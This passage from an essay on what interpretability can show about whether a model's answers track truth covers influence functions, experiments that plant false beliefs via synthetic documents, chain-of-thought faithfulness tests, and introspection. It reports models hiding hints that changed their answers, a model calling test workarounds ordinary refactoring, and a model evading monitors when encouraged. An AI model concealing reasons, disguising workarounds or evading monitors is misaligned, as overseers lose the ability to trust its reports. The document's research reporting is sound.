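We can also use a traced circuit to predict other answers. A model that reaches "Austin" from Dallas by way of Texas will probably answer "Austin" for Fort Worth too, whereas one that memorised a pairing for Dallas might not. But suppose another model's training texts had all given Houston as the capital of Texas. Its circuit would run from Dallas to Texas to Houston, and suppressing "Texas" would make "Houston" less likely in the same way. We need to know the capital of Texas to tell that only the first model is right, because the circuits don't show it.

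### Which texts led to the answer?

Circuits show how the weights produced an answer, but not how the weights came to be that way. For that, the engineer needs to know which training texts made the difference. She could remove one text, train the model again and see whether it still answers "toxic", but doing this for millions of texts would be far too expensive. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model:

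influence of a text on an answer = g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(text).

Here g(text) lists the small changes to the weights that would most quickly make the text more probable, and g(answer) does the same for the answer. H describes how the model's overall error curves as the weights change, and including it corrects for some weights being more sensitive than others. The influence is high if the changes that make the text more probable also make the answer more probable. The formula assumes that training has reached a point where no small change would reduce the error, which is rarely true of language models. H is also so large that researchers have to approximate it.

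The training passages that most influence a model's belief in a fact are often not the ones that state it. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched all 365 million passages in the training text of a model with 8 billion weights. For each of about 5,400 facts, they compared the most influential passages with those retrieved by an ordinary text search. The text search was much better at finding passages that stated the fact. But one further training step on a single influential passage raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for a passage from the text search.

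In one case the model correctly answered that a man called Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. The training passage that most influenced this answer was about a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. Chang and colleagues suggest that in cases like this the model may have no information about the person and base its answer on the name. They also found that influential passages stated the relevant fact more often for larger models and after longer training.

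Their test measures what a model that has finished training would learn from a passage, so it may underrate a passage that the model already learned a fact from early on. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, therefore retrained models without the relevant sentences. They trained one model on Wikipedia, where at least ten sentences named both parts of each of 3,221 facts, such as Paris and France. The model got 20.5% of these facts right, or about 660. They then removed every sentence they could find that named both parts of a fact the model had learned, along with many that named only one, and trained a second model on the rest.

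The second model's accuracy was only 3.2 points lower. It got 261 facts wrong that the first model had gotten right, but it still got about 400 others that the first model had gotten right. The filter may have missed some sentences, because people and places go by many names. The questions were also multiple choice, with about 32 options on average, so a model could get some right by choosing common answers. The second model also got some facts right that the first had gotten wrong. For example, its training text no longer contained "Warsaw", which had competed with "Prague" as the answer for the capital of the Czech Republic.

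Sindlinger and colleagues then applied influence functions to the facts that did depend on the removed sentences. Among the ten most influential sentences for each fact, only 19% named both parts of it, while 66% named just one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The influence functions may have missed the real causes, or sentences that name one part may have helped, since the researchers had removed many of those too. Each model came from a single training run, and all were small, so larger ones may behave differently.

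Attribution can work better when a model cannot guess the answer. *DATE-LM* (2025) altered the answers in some training examples so that a text search could not find the source by matching words. Influence methods then did better than text search, and removing the examples they picked out changed the model's answers most. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses invented facts, which a model can learn only from the documents that state them. The documents that influence an answer may therefore differ most from those that state the fact when the subject is familiar and the model can combine what it has read about many similar things.

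A model's training text may contain excellent evidence for an answer that the model gives for some other reason, as Lehrer's lawyer had a sound argument but relied on the cards. So if the engineer finds a good report in the training text, she can't assume that the model's answer depends on it. She also can't assume that an answer is unreliable just because the texts that influenced it don't state it. For example, people with Ethiopian first names are more likely than others to die in Addis Ababa, so a guess based on such a name has a likelihood ratio above 1, although it will often be wrong.

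In the two-model example, an influence function should at least find the reports about the compound. It might miss them if the firm had published 1,000 nearly identical copies, because removing any one copy would have almost no effect, even if removing all of them would change the answer. If it does find the reports, the engineer knows which chemists to call. No other inspection method leads her so directly from the model towards the facts. But the reports have the same influence in both worlds, so she still has to call the chemists to learn which world she is in.

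### Planting a false belief

Developers can be much more certain what caused a belief if they planted it themselves. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false claims, one at a time, in copies of a Llama model with 70 billion weights. One was that cakes normally bake at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. For each claim, the researchers described a world in which it was true and had a language model write 40,000 documents set in that world, including articles and textbook passages. They then trained a copy of Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

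They then tested how deeply the model held the belief. When they asked it to write software for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, its responses usually fitted the planted temperature. For most kinds of claim, the model also kept its belief after being warned that its recent training had included something false, and after debating another model that argued against the claim. When they instead wrote the claim into the model's instructions, it used the claim in similar tasks but often abandoned it under pressure. In a separate test, giving a reasoning model more time to think barely changed what it had learned from the documents.

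Planting claims worked less well when they contradicted basic knowledge. A model that had been taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used this law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. Its states weren't coherent enough to meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standard, so it isn't clear which law it believed.

A newer method can plant claims without training a separate model for each one. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a small model on documents about thousands of false claims, with each document preceded by its claim in a special tag. They then put new claims in the tag and asked simple questions. The original model acted on the claim without mentioning the tag 9% of the time, compared with 86% for the model trained on 10,000 claims. The trained model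 still abandoned claims under pressure more easily than models trained on a single claim.

Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs that the model secretly took the claims to be false. They translated its activations partway through the calculation into words, and counted those like "false" and "wrong". These words appeared often when the original model processed a false claim, but in the trained model they appeared about as rarely as they did for true claims. The researchers later rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag, which raised its scores further. They warn that this trained the model on the measure itself, so the higher scores may not reflect deeper belief.

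These experiments deliberately create something close to the invented world. The researchers would have produced the same documents about cakes whatever the right temperature was, so the documents have a likelihood ratio of 1. Yet a standard truth probe classified most of the planted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. Suppose such a probe marks 90% of true statements as true, but only 10% of ordinary falsehoods. A "true" result is then nine times as likely for a true statement as for an ordinary falsehood. If the probe also marks 90% of planted falsehoods as true, the result is equally likely for a true statement and a planted falsehood, so it provides no evidence about which of the two a claim is.

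### What the same weights can't reveal

The weights, activations and training text are the same whether the reports came from real tests or a firm invented them. Inspecting them, even with better instruments, therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the engineer's suspicion that a firm invented the reports. Reynolds makes a similar point about the origin of the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A calibrated instrument may support the sentence well, while a language model may produce the same words only because such numbers are common in reports of that kind.

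But most real forgeries have flaws. Suppose the engineer traces the answer to a set of reports and notices that they give identical measurements for different experiments. If 40% of invented sets contain such repetitions and only 2% of honest ones do, the likelihood ratio is 20. If she had thought there was a 20% chance that a firm invented the reports, she should now raise it to about 83%. Attribution helped her find the reports, but those two rates have to come from people who have investigated fraud.

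She needs less outside information to show that an answer follows an irrelevant cue. Suppose she asks a model whether each of 1,000 compounds is toxic, once under a name ending in "-ide", like "cyanide", and once under a name that doesn't. The model answers "toxic" for 800 of them under the "-ide" name and for 400 under the other. It must have given different answers about at least 400 compounds, and one answer in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 400 of its 2,000 answers are wrong. She can tell this without knowing which answers are right, as with the moral judgements that changed with the order of the cases.

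Circuit tracing could then show whether a feature for the ending was responsible. If suppressing that feature made the answers agree, she would have found the cause of the inconsistency and a good reason to distrust the answers that depended on the feature. This would be an undercutting debunking argument, and it could succeed even if the ending never appeared in the model's explanations. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mismatch when their model added two numbers by a different method from the one in its explanation.

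Inspection can also sometimes expose a planted belief. In a stricter test of their probes, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model and added 20 claims that they had not planted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the planted falsehoods, and they couldn't do so just by recognising planted material, because some of the true claims were planted too. But they may have picked up on a trace of the documents' wording rather than disbelief, since the documents for false claims contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

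The probes missed the most plausible falsehoods. They missed every planted claim about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about slightly earlier events. Nothing else the model had learned conflicted strongly with these claims. Likewise, nothing else a model had learned would conflict strongly with a firm's invented reports about a new compound.

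## Whether a model's own stated reasons meet the demand

Someone who can't inspect a model's activations can still ask the model why it answered "toxic". Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. People often read this text as an explanation of the answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, 244 treated them as a way to interpret the model.

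A stated reason shows that an answer tracks the truth only if three conditions hold. The reason must be faithful, meaning that it helped cause the answer. It must also be good evidence for the answer. Finally, the model's confidence must match how often such answers are right.

A faithful reason can be good or bad evidence, and so can an unfaithful one. The table gives an example of each combination for a model that says a compound is toxic.

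| | The stated reason tracks the truth | The stated reason does not track the truth |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The model cites a careful laboratory's report, and that report led to its answer. | The model cites a firm's report, and that report led to its answer, but the firm made it up. |
| **Not faithful** | The model cites a careful laboratory's report, but it answered "toxic" because the compound's name ends in "-ide". | The model cites the firm's invented report, but it answered "toxic" because of the "-ide" ending. |

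Lehrer's lawyer would be like the model at the bottom left if he told a colleague that the sound argument had convinced him, when he had relied on the cards.

Which property matters more depends on what the user wants to know. If she cares only about this compound, a careful laboratory's report is good evidence, whatever led the model to cite it. If she wants to know whether to trust the model's next answer, she needs to know how it produces its answers, because a model that bases them on compounds' names will eventually mislead her.

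### Hints that models follow but don't mention

Researchers rarely know all the causes of a model's answer, so they test faithfulness by adding a cause themselves. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this with two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes their experiment and extends it to 12 models with published weights. The method has three steps.

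1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A.
3. If the model switches to A, check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Chen and colleagues found that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

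The third step can make a model look less faithful than it is, because models sometimes change their answers for no particular reason. Suppose that after a hint, 60 answers switch to the hinted option and 10 switch to each of the two other options. About 10 of the 60 would probably have switched anyway. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 15 cases, that is 25% of all 60 switches but 30% of the 50 that the hint caused.

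Young tested 12 models on 498 questions, each asked without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers. The hints changed 10,276 of them. Models acknowledged the hints at rates ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) or to someone else's opinion (53.9%).

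These rates depend on the method used to classify cases. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Comparing models within one study is therefore more informative than comparing figures from different studies.

Young also notes that about 6.7% of the official answers in one question set are wrong, but that this doesn't affect the results. A model that says it followed the professor has given a faithful reason whether or not the professor was right.

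Young counted keywords and found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers. Young concludes that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. The count doesn't establish this, because final answers are usually shorter and a chain of thought can mention the professor without saying that his opinion made a difference. But a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

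Other experiments change the reasoning instead of the question. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning probably wasn't a cause of it. The answer changed much more often on some tasks than on others. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a more recent study that used probes on activations and found models settling on an answer early, then writing more reasoning as if they hadn't.

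A model can also misdescribe a cause that no researcher planted. When Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked a model how it had added two numbers, it described the school method of carrying the one, but the circuits they traced had computed the sum differently. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) lists descriptions of calculations among the self-reports that models can get wrong. Yet the school method is an excellent reason to believe the sum. Anyone can check that 7 + 8 is 15, and that carrying the one makes 47 + 38 equal 85. The model's explanation justifies its answer without describing how it got there, so it doesn't help predict which sums the model will get wrong.

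### When the task needs written reasoning

A model can use a remark about a professor without writing anything down, because the remark is so simple. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025) that chains of thought are more informative when a model can't do the task without them. The paper compares a chain of thought to a scratchpad. Someone who multiplies two large numbers on paper has to write down the intermediate results, even if she doesn't want to explain herself.

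METR gave three models mathematics questions that they had got wrong in ten out of ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. If a model then got the question right, it had almost certainly used the clue. Earlier tests of this kind used multiple-choice questions, so a model that ignored the clue and guessed among four options would be right about a quarter of the time. Researchers would wrongly count those correct answers as unfaithful because the model's reasoning didn't mention the clue. METR's questions had whole-number answers and no options, so a lucky guess was very unlikely.

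METR wrote 131 clues, some of which took work to understand. One gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. In 21,272 runs, the models were given clues they couldn't use without written reasoning. METR found only three of these runs in which a model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue.

This result uses a relaxed standard of faithfulness. By the stricter standard, which requires the model to acknowledge that it used a clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. METR illustrates the difference with the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". A hypothetical model writes that it dreamt it should multiply 8 by 2, adds 7 to the result, and answers 23. The dream is made up, but the arithmetic shows that the model used the clue. A reader can therefore learn what caused an answer from a text that gives a false account of the cause.

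METR then asked another language model to judge from the reasoning alone whether a clue had been used. The model flagged 99.3% of the cases with a clue and 3.8% of those without, so a positive verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 26. But most positive verdicts would be wrong if only 1% of answers relied on a clue, as with the toxicity test.

The models METR tested often ignored the clues, so the researchers used an unnatural prompt to make them use the clues reliably. They worried that the prompt might also have made the models mention the clues more often. Modest attempts to get the models to disguise their reasoning did not change the results much.

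### Monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

METR's argument covers fewer tasks as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can do many more tasks with its reasoning switched off than earlier models could. It also cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task a model can manage this way may have grown about tenfold.

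OpenAI measures what it calls monitorability, which is how well one model, the monitor, can work out what another model did. In some tests, OpenAI adds a hint or makes another change, and the monitor has to work out whether this influenced the answer. In others, it has to work out which steps the model took to solve a problem, or whether the model cheated on a coding task. The monitor is given only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answers, or everything. Its score depends on how often it detects the behaviour and how often it correctly reports that there was none.

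When the monitor had only the chain of thought, it did worse with Astra than with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol for most lengths of reasoning. Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length.

The gap remained in other tests. When OpenAI tested whether a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers to health questions, the answers shifted, but the grounds in its reasoning looked independent of the opinion. In some coding tasks that could not be completed honestly, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code reorganisation, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described its own as getting round the rules. OpenAI doesn't take Astra's wording as proof of deliberate concealment.

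The final answers were sometimes more informative than before. On the same health questions, Astra's answers cited the patient's opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. Someone who reads only the chain of thought may therefore reach a different view of which model is more faithful than someone who reads only the answer.

All these tests left the models free to reason as they normally would. When OpenAI encouraged Astra to evade its monitors, Astra sometimes succeeded, and did so more often than the earlier model. Lower monitorability makes good behaviour harder to confirm, but it doesn't mean that behaviour is worse, and Astra violated fewer restrictions overall in OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses the need to audit models in ways that go beyond their chains of thought.

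### Can a model observe its own states?

A person usually knows that she is hungry without watching her own behaviour, while other people have to infer it from what she says and does. Philosophers call this privileged access. If models had it, their self-reports could give users information that an observer could not work out from the text.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) sets a strict standard for saying that a model has privileged access to a fact about itself. The model must be able to work out the fact reliably because its internal states encode it, and an observer who sees only the model's input and output must not be able to.

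Some apparent successes fail this standard. One study reported that a model could identify its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. Song and colleagues then found that the model was judging by the style of what it had written. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, it generally reported a high temperature, and when asked for a factual one, it reported a low temperature, whatever the real setting. A different model that read the same text did just as well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result, in which models' judgements of whether a sentence was grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

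Lindsey's experiments gave a more positive result. He requires an accurate self-report to depend on the state it describes, so that the report would change if the state were different. This is close to sensitivity, applied to beliefs about oneself. For example, a model would fail this requirement if it correctly called itself a transformer, a common design for language models, only because its developers trained it to say so. It would still say so if it had a different design.

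Lindsey tested this with a method called concept injection.

1. Record the model's activations for a text in capital letters and subtract those for an ordinary text. The difference represents the idea of capital letters.
2. Add this difference to the activations while the model is doing something else.
3. Tell the model that someone may have injected a thought, and ask whether it notices one and what it is about.

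Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models he tested, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when he injected it at a suitable layer and strength. Lucky guessing is unlikely to explain this. Some trials had no injection, which would expose a model that tended to answer yes regardless. The model also had to name the concept, and if it answered yes at random 20% of the time and then guessed among 50 concepts, it would be right in only 0.4% of trials. It could not have inferred the concept from its own output either, because it reported an injected thought before it had written anything that would reveal one.

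Another of Lindsey's experiments shows that a self-report can depend on the right kind of state and still be wrong. He inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply as if the model had written it. When asked about the word, the model said it was an accident. But if he had also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer seems to have depended on its earlier states, but because Lindsey had altered them, the model claimed a choice it hadn't made.

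The wording of a question can greatly affect what a model reports about its own states. *Latent Introspection* (2026) injected a concept while a model processed earlier text, removed it, and then asked the model whether there had been an injection. With a simple question, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. That likelihood ratio of 1.5 alone would suggest that the model could detect almost nothing. When the prompt also explained how a model might have access to its earlier states, the probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. If that means percentage points, the false positive rate was 0.8% and the likelihood ratio was about 50.

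Aoki and colleagues tested whether models can control their states as well as report them. An earlier study had shown models example sentences labelled by a probe and told them to write a new sentence matching one of the labels. The models succeeded, but if the probe measured moral goodness, for instance, they could succeed just by writing something kind.

To prevent this, Aoki and colleagues required each model to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn they gave it a score based on its activations, without telling it what the score measured. One group of runs rewarded activations that a probe classified as positive in sentiment, another rewarded negative ones, and a third gave random scores. In one typical test the activations became more positive in all three groups. Without the other two groups, the drift in the first would have looked like successful control. Across four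 models and three sets of sentences, some effects were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent.

This doesn't contradict Lindsey's main result, since a person can notice that her heart is racing without being able to slow it. Lindsey did find that models could represent aquariums more strongly when told to think about them while writing an unrelated sentence. But the instruction named aquariums, so by Aoki and colleagues' standard the models didn't need privileged access.

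Perfect introspection would make a model's stated reasons faithful, but it would not show whether the model's evidence tracked the truth. The models in the tested world and the invented world would both accurately state that they had relied on reports of toxicity, but neither could observe whether a chemist or a firm had written those reports.

### Confidence and evidence

A model's output can also include a confidence level for each answer. The model is calibrated if these levels match its accuracy, so that, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The table compares three hypothetical models that each answer 100 questions.

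| Model | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 50 | 35 | 0 points |
| A | 90% | 50 | 45 | 0 points |
| B | 70% | 50 | 30 | 10 points |
| B | 90% | 50 | 35 | 20 points |
| C | 80% | 100 | 80 | 0 points |

A common measure, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps and gives more weight to groups with more answers. It is 0 for A, 15 points for B and 0 for C.

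A and C are both perfectly calibrated and both get 80 answers right, but only A's confidence helps a user decide which answers to check. A gives 90% confidence for 45 of its 80 right answers and 5 of its 20 wrong ones, so a "90%" from A has a likelihood ratio of (45/80)/(5/20), or 2.25, in favour of the answer being right. An "80%" from C has a ratio of 1, because C gives 80% for every answer. The toxicologist who calls every compound in a family toxic could be calibrated as C is, by always claiming 95% confidence.

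Calibration also doesn't help users who never see the model's confidence. DeVilling points out that a model could answer 35 of 50 questions correctly, have an internal confidence of 70% in each answer, and still write "The answer is X" every time.

A believer who responds properly to evidence should become more confident when she gets good evidence and should ignore irrelevant evidence. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested this by giving models questions with different kinds of supporting text and asking for an answer and a level of confidence. These are the results for GPT-4o on 200 science questions:

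| Text supplied with the question | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Correct evidence | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| The right answer, reached by guesswork or vague memory | 90.2% | 88.0% |
| Evidence about a different question | 86.1% | 70.0% |
| Evidence altered to conflict with the correct evidence | 87.5% | 67.5% |

Correct evidence raised both confidence and accuracy, as it should. Irrelevant evidence should have changed neither, but it lowered the model's confidence by 6.4 points. The guesswork row is harder to interpret. Accuracy rose by 15 points, so the model often adopted the guess, although its confidence fell slightly. The guesses in this experiment were always right, but the model had no way to detect that, and adopting wrong guesses would have produced wrong answers.

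The mismatch between confidence and accuracy was much larger on arithmetic word problems. Without supporting text, GPT-4o reported an average confidence of 92.4% but got only 24% right. Text that conflicted with the correct solution raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 74% to 93.1% and lowered its accuracy from 7.8% to 2.3%. Kim and colleagues also found that more credible or more detailed evidence raised the models' stated confidence but didn't always improve their accuracy or calibration.

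Developers have since replaced both models, but the problem seems to remain, since the two models in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* leaned towards sources they had been told were never right. OpenAI reports some improvement in how openly its models express doubt. When it simulated Astra's work on 54,218 of its own coding tasks, its monitor flagged concealed uncertainty less often than for GPT-5.6 Sol. This result concerns whether the model discloses uncertainty, not whether that uncertainty matches its mistakes.

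### What outside checks add

A developer can measure calibration only by comparing the model's answers with answers from another source. If she asks the model to grade its own reasons and counts its approval as success, she repeats Roxanne's mistake with the fuel gauge. Tests of faithfulness and introspection need outside information too. Young could tell accurate self-reports from invented ones only because he knew which hints the models had received, and Lindsey could only because he knew which concepts he had injected.

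Marchal and colleagues argue that trust in AI systems that produce knowledge should depend on properties that people can verify, including demonstrable competence and falsifiability. They propose technical records of where information came from to support these properties. A model's stated reasons can help if they are specific enough. A user can't look up "studies suggest it is toxic," but if she is told that a named laboratory found that the substance killed most of the liver cells in a sample, she can check whether the laboratory exists and find out what it did. The reason is then useful as a lead, even if something else caused the model's answer.

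Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that she is in the tested world or the invented one. She asks the model why it believes the compound is toxic, and it cites the reports. This answer is faithful, but it doesn't change her 50% estimate, because the model would give it in either world. She then sends a sample to an independent laboratory, which uses a test as good as the chemists' own. A positive result raises her probability that the compound is toxic to 95%, and a negative one lowers it to 5%. If the model can look up new results, a negative one could also lead it to correct its next answer. The test gives her information that the model's answer doesn't, because the test result depends on the compound and not on what anyone has written about it.
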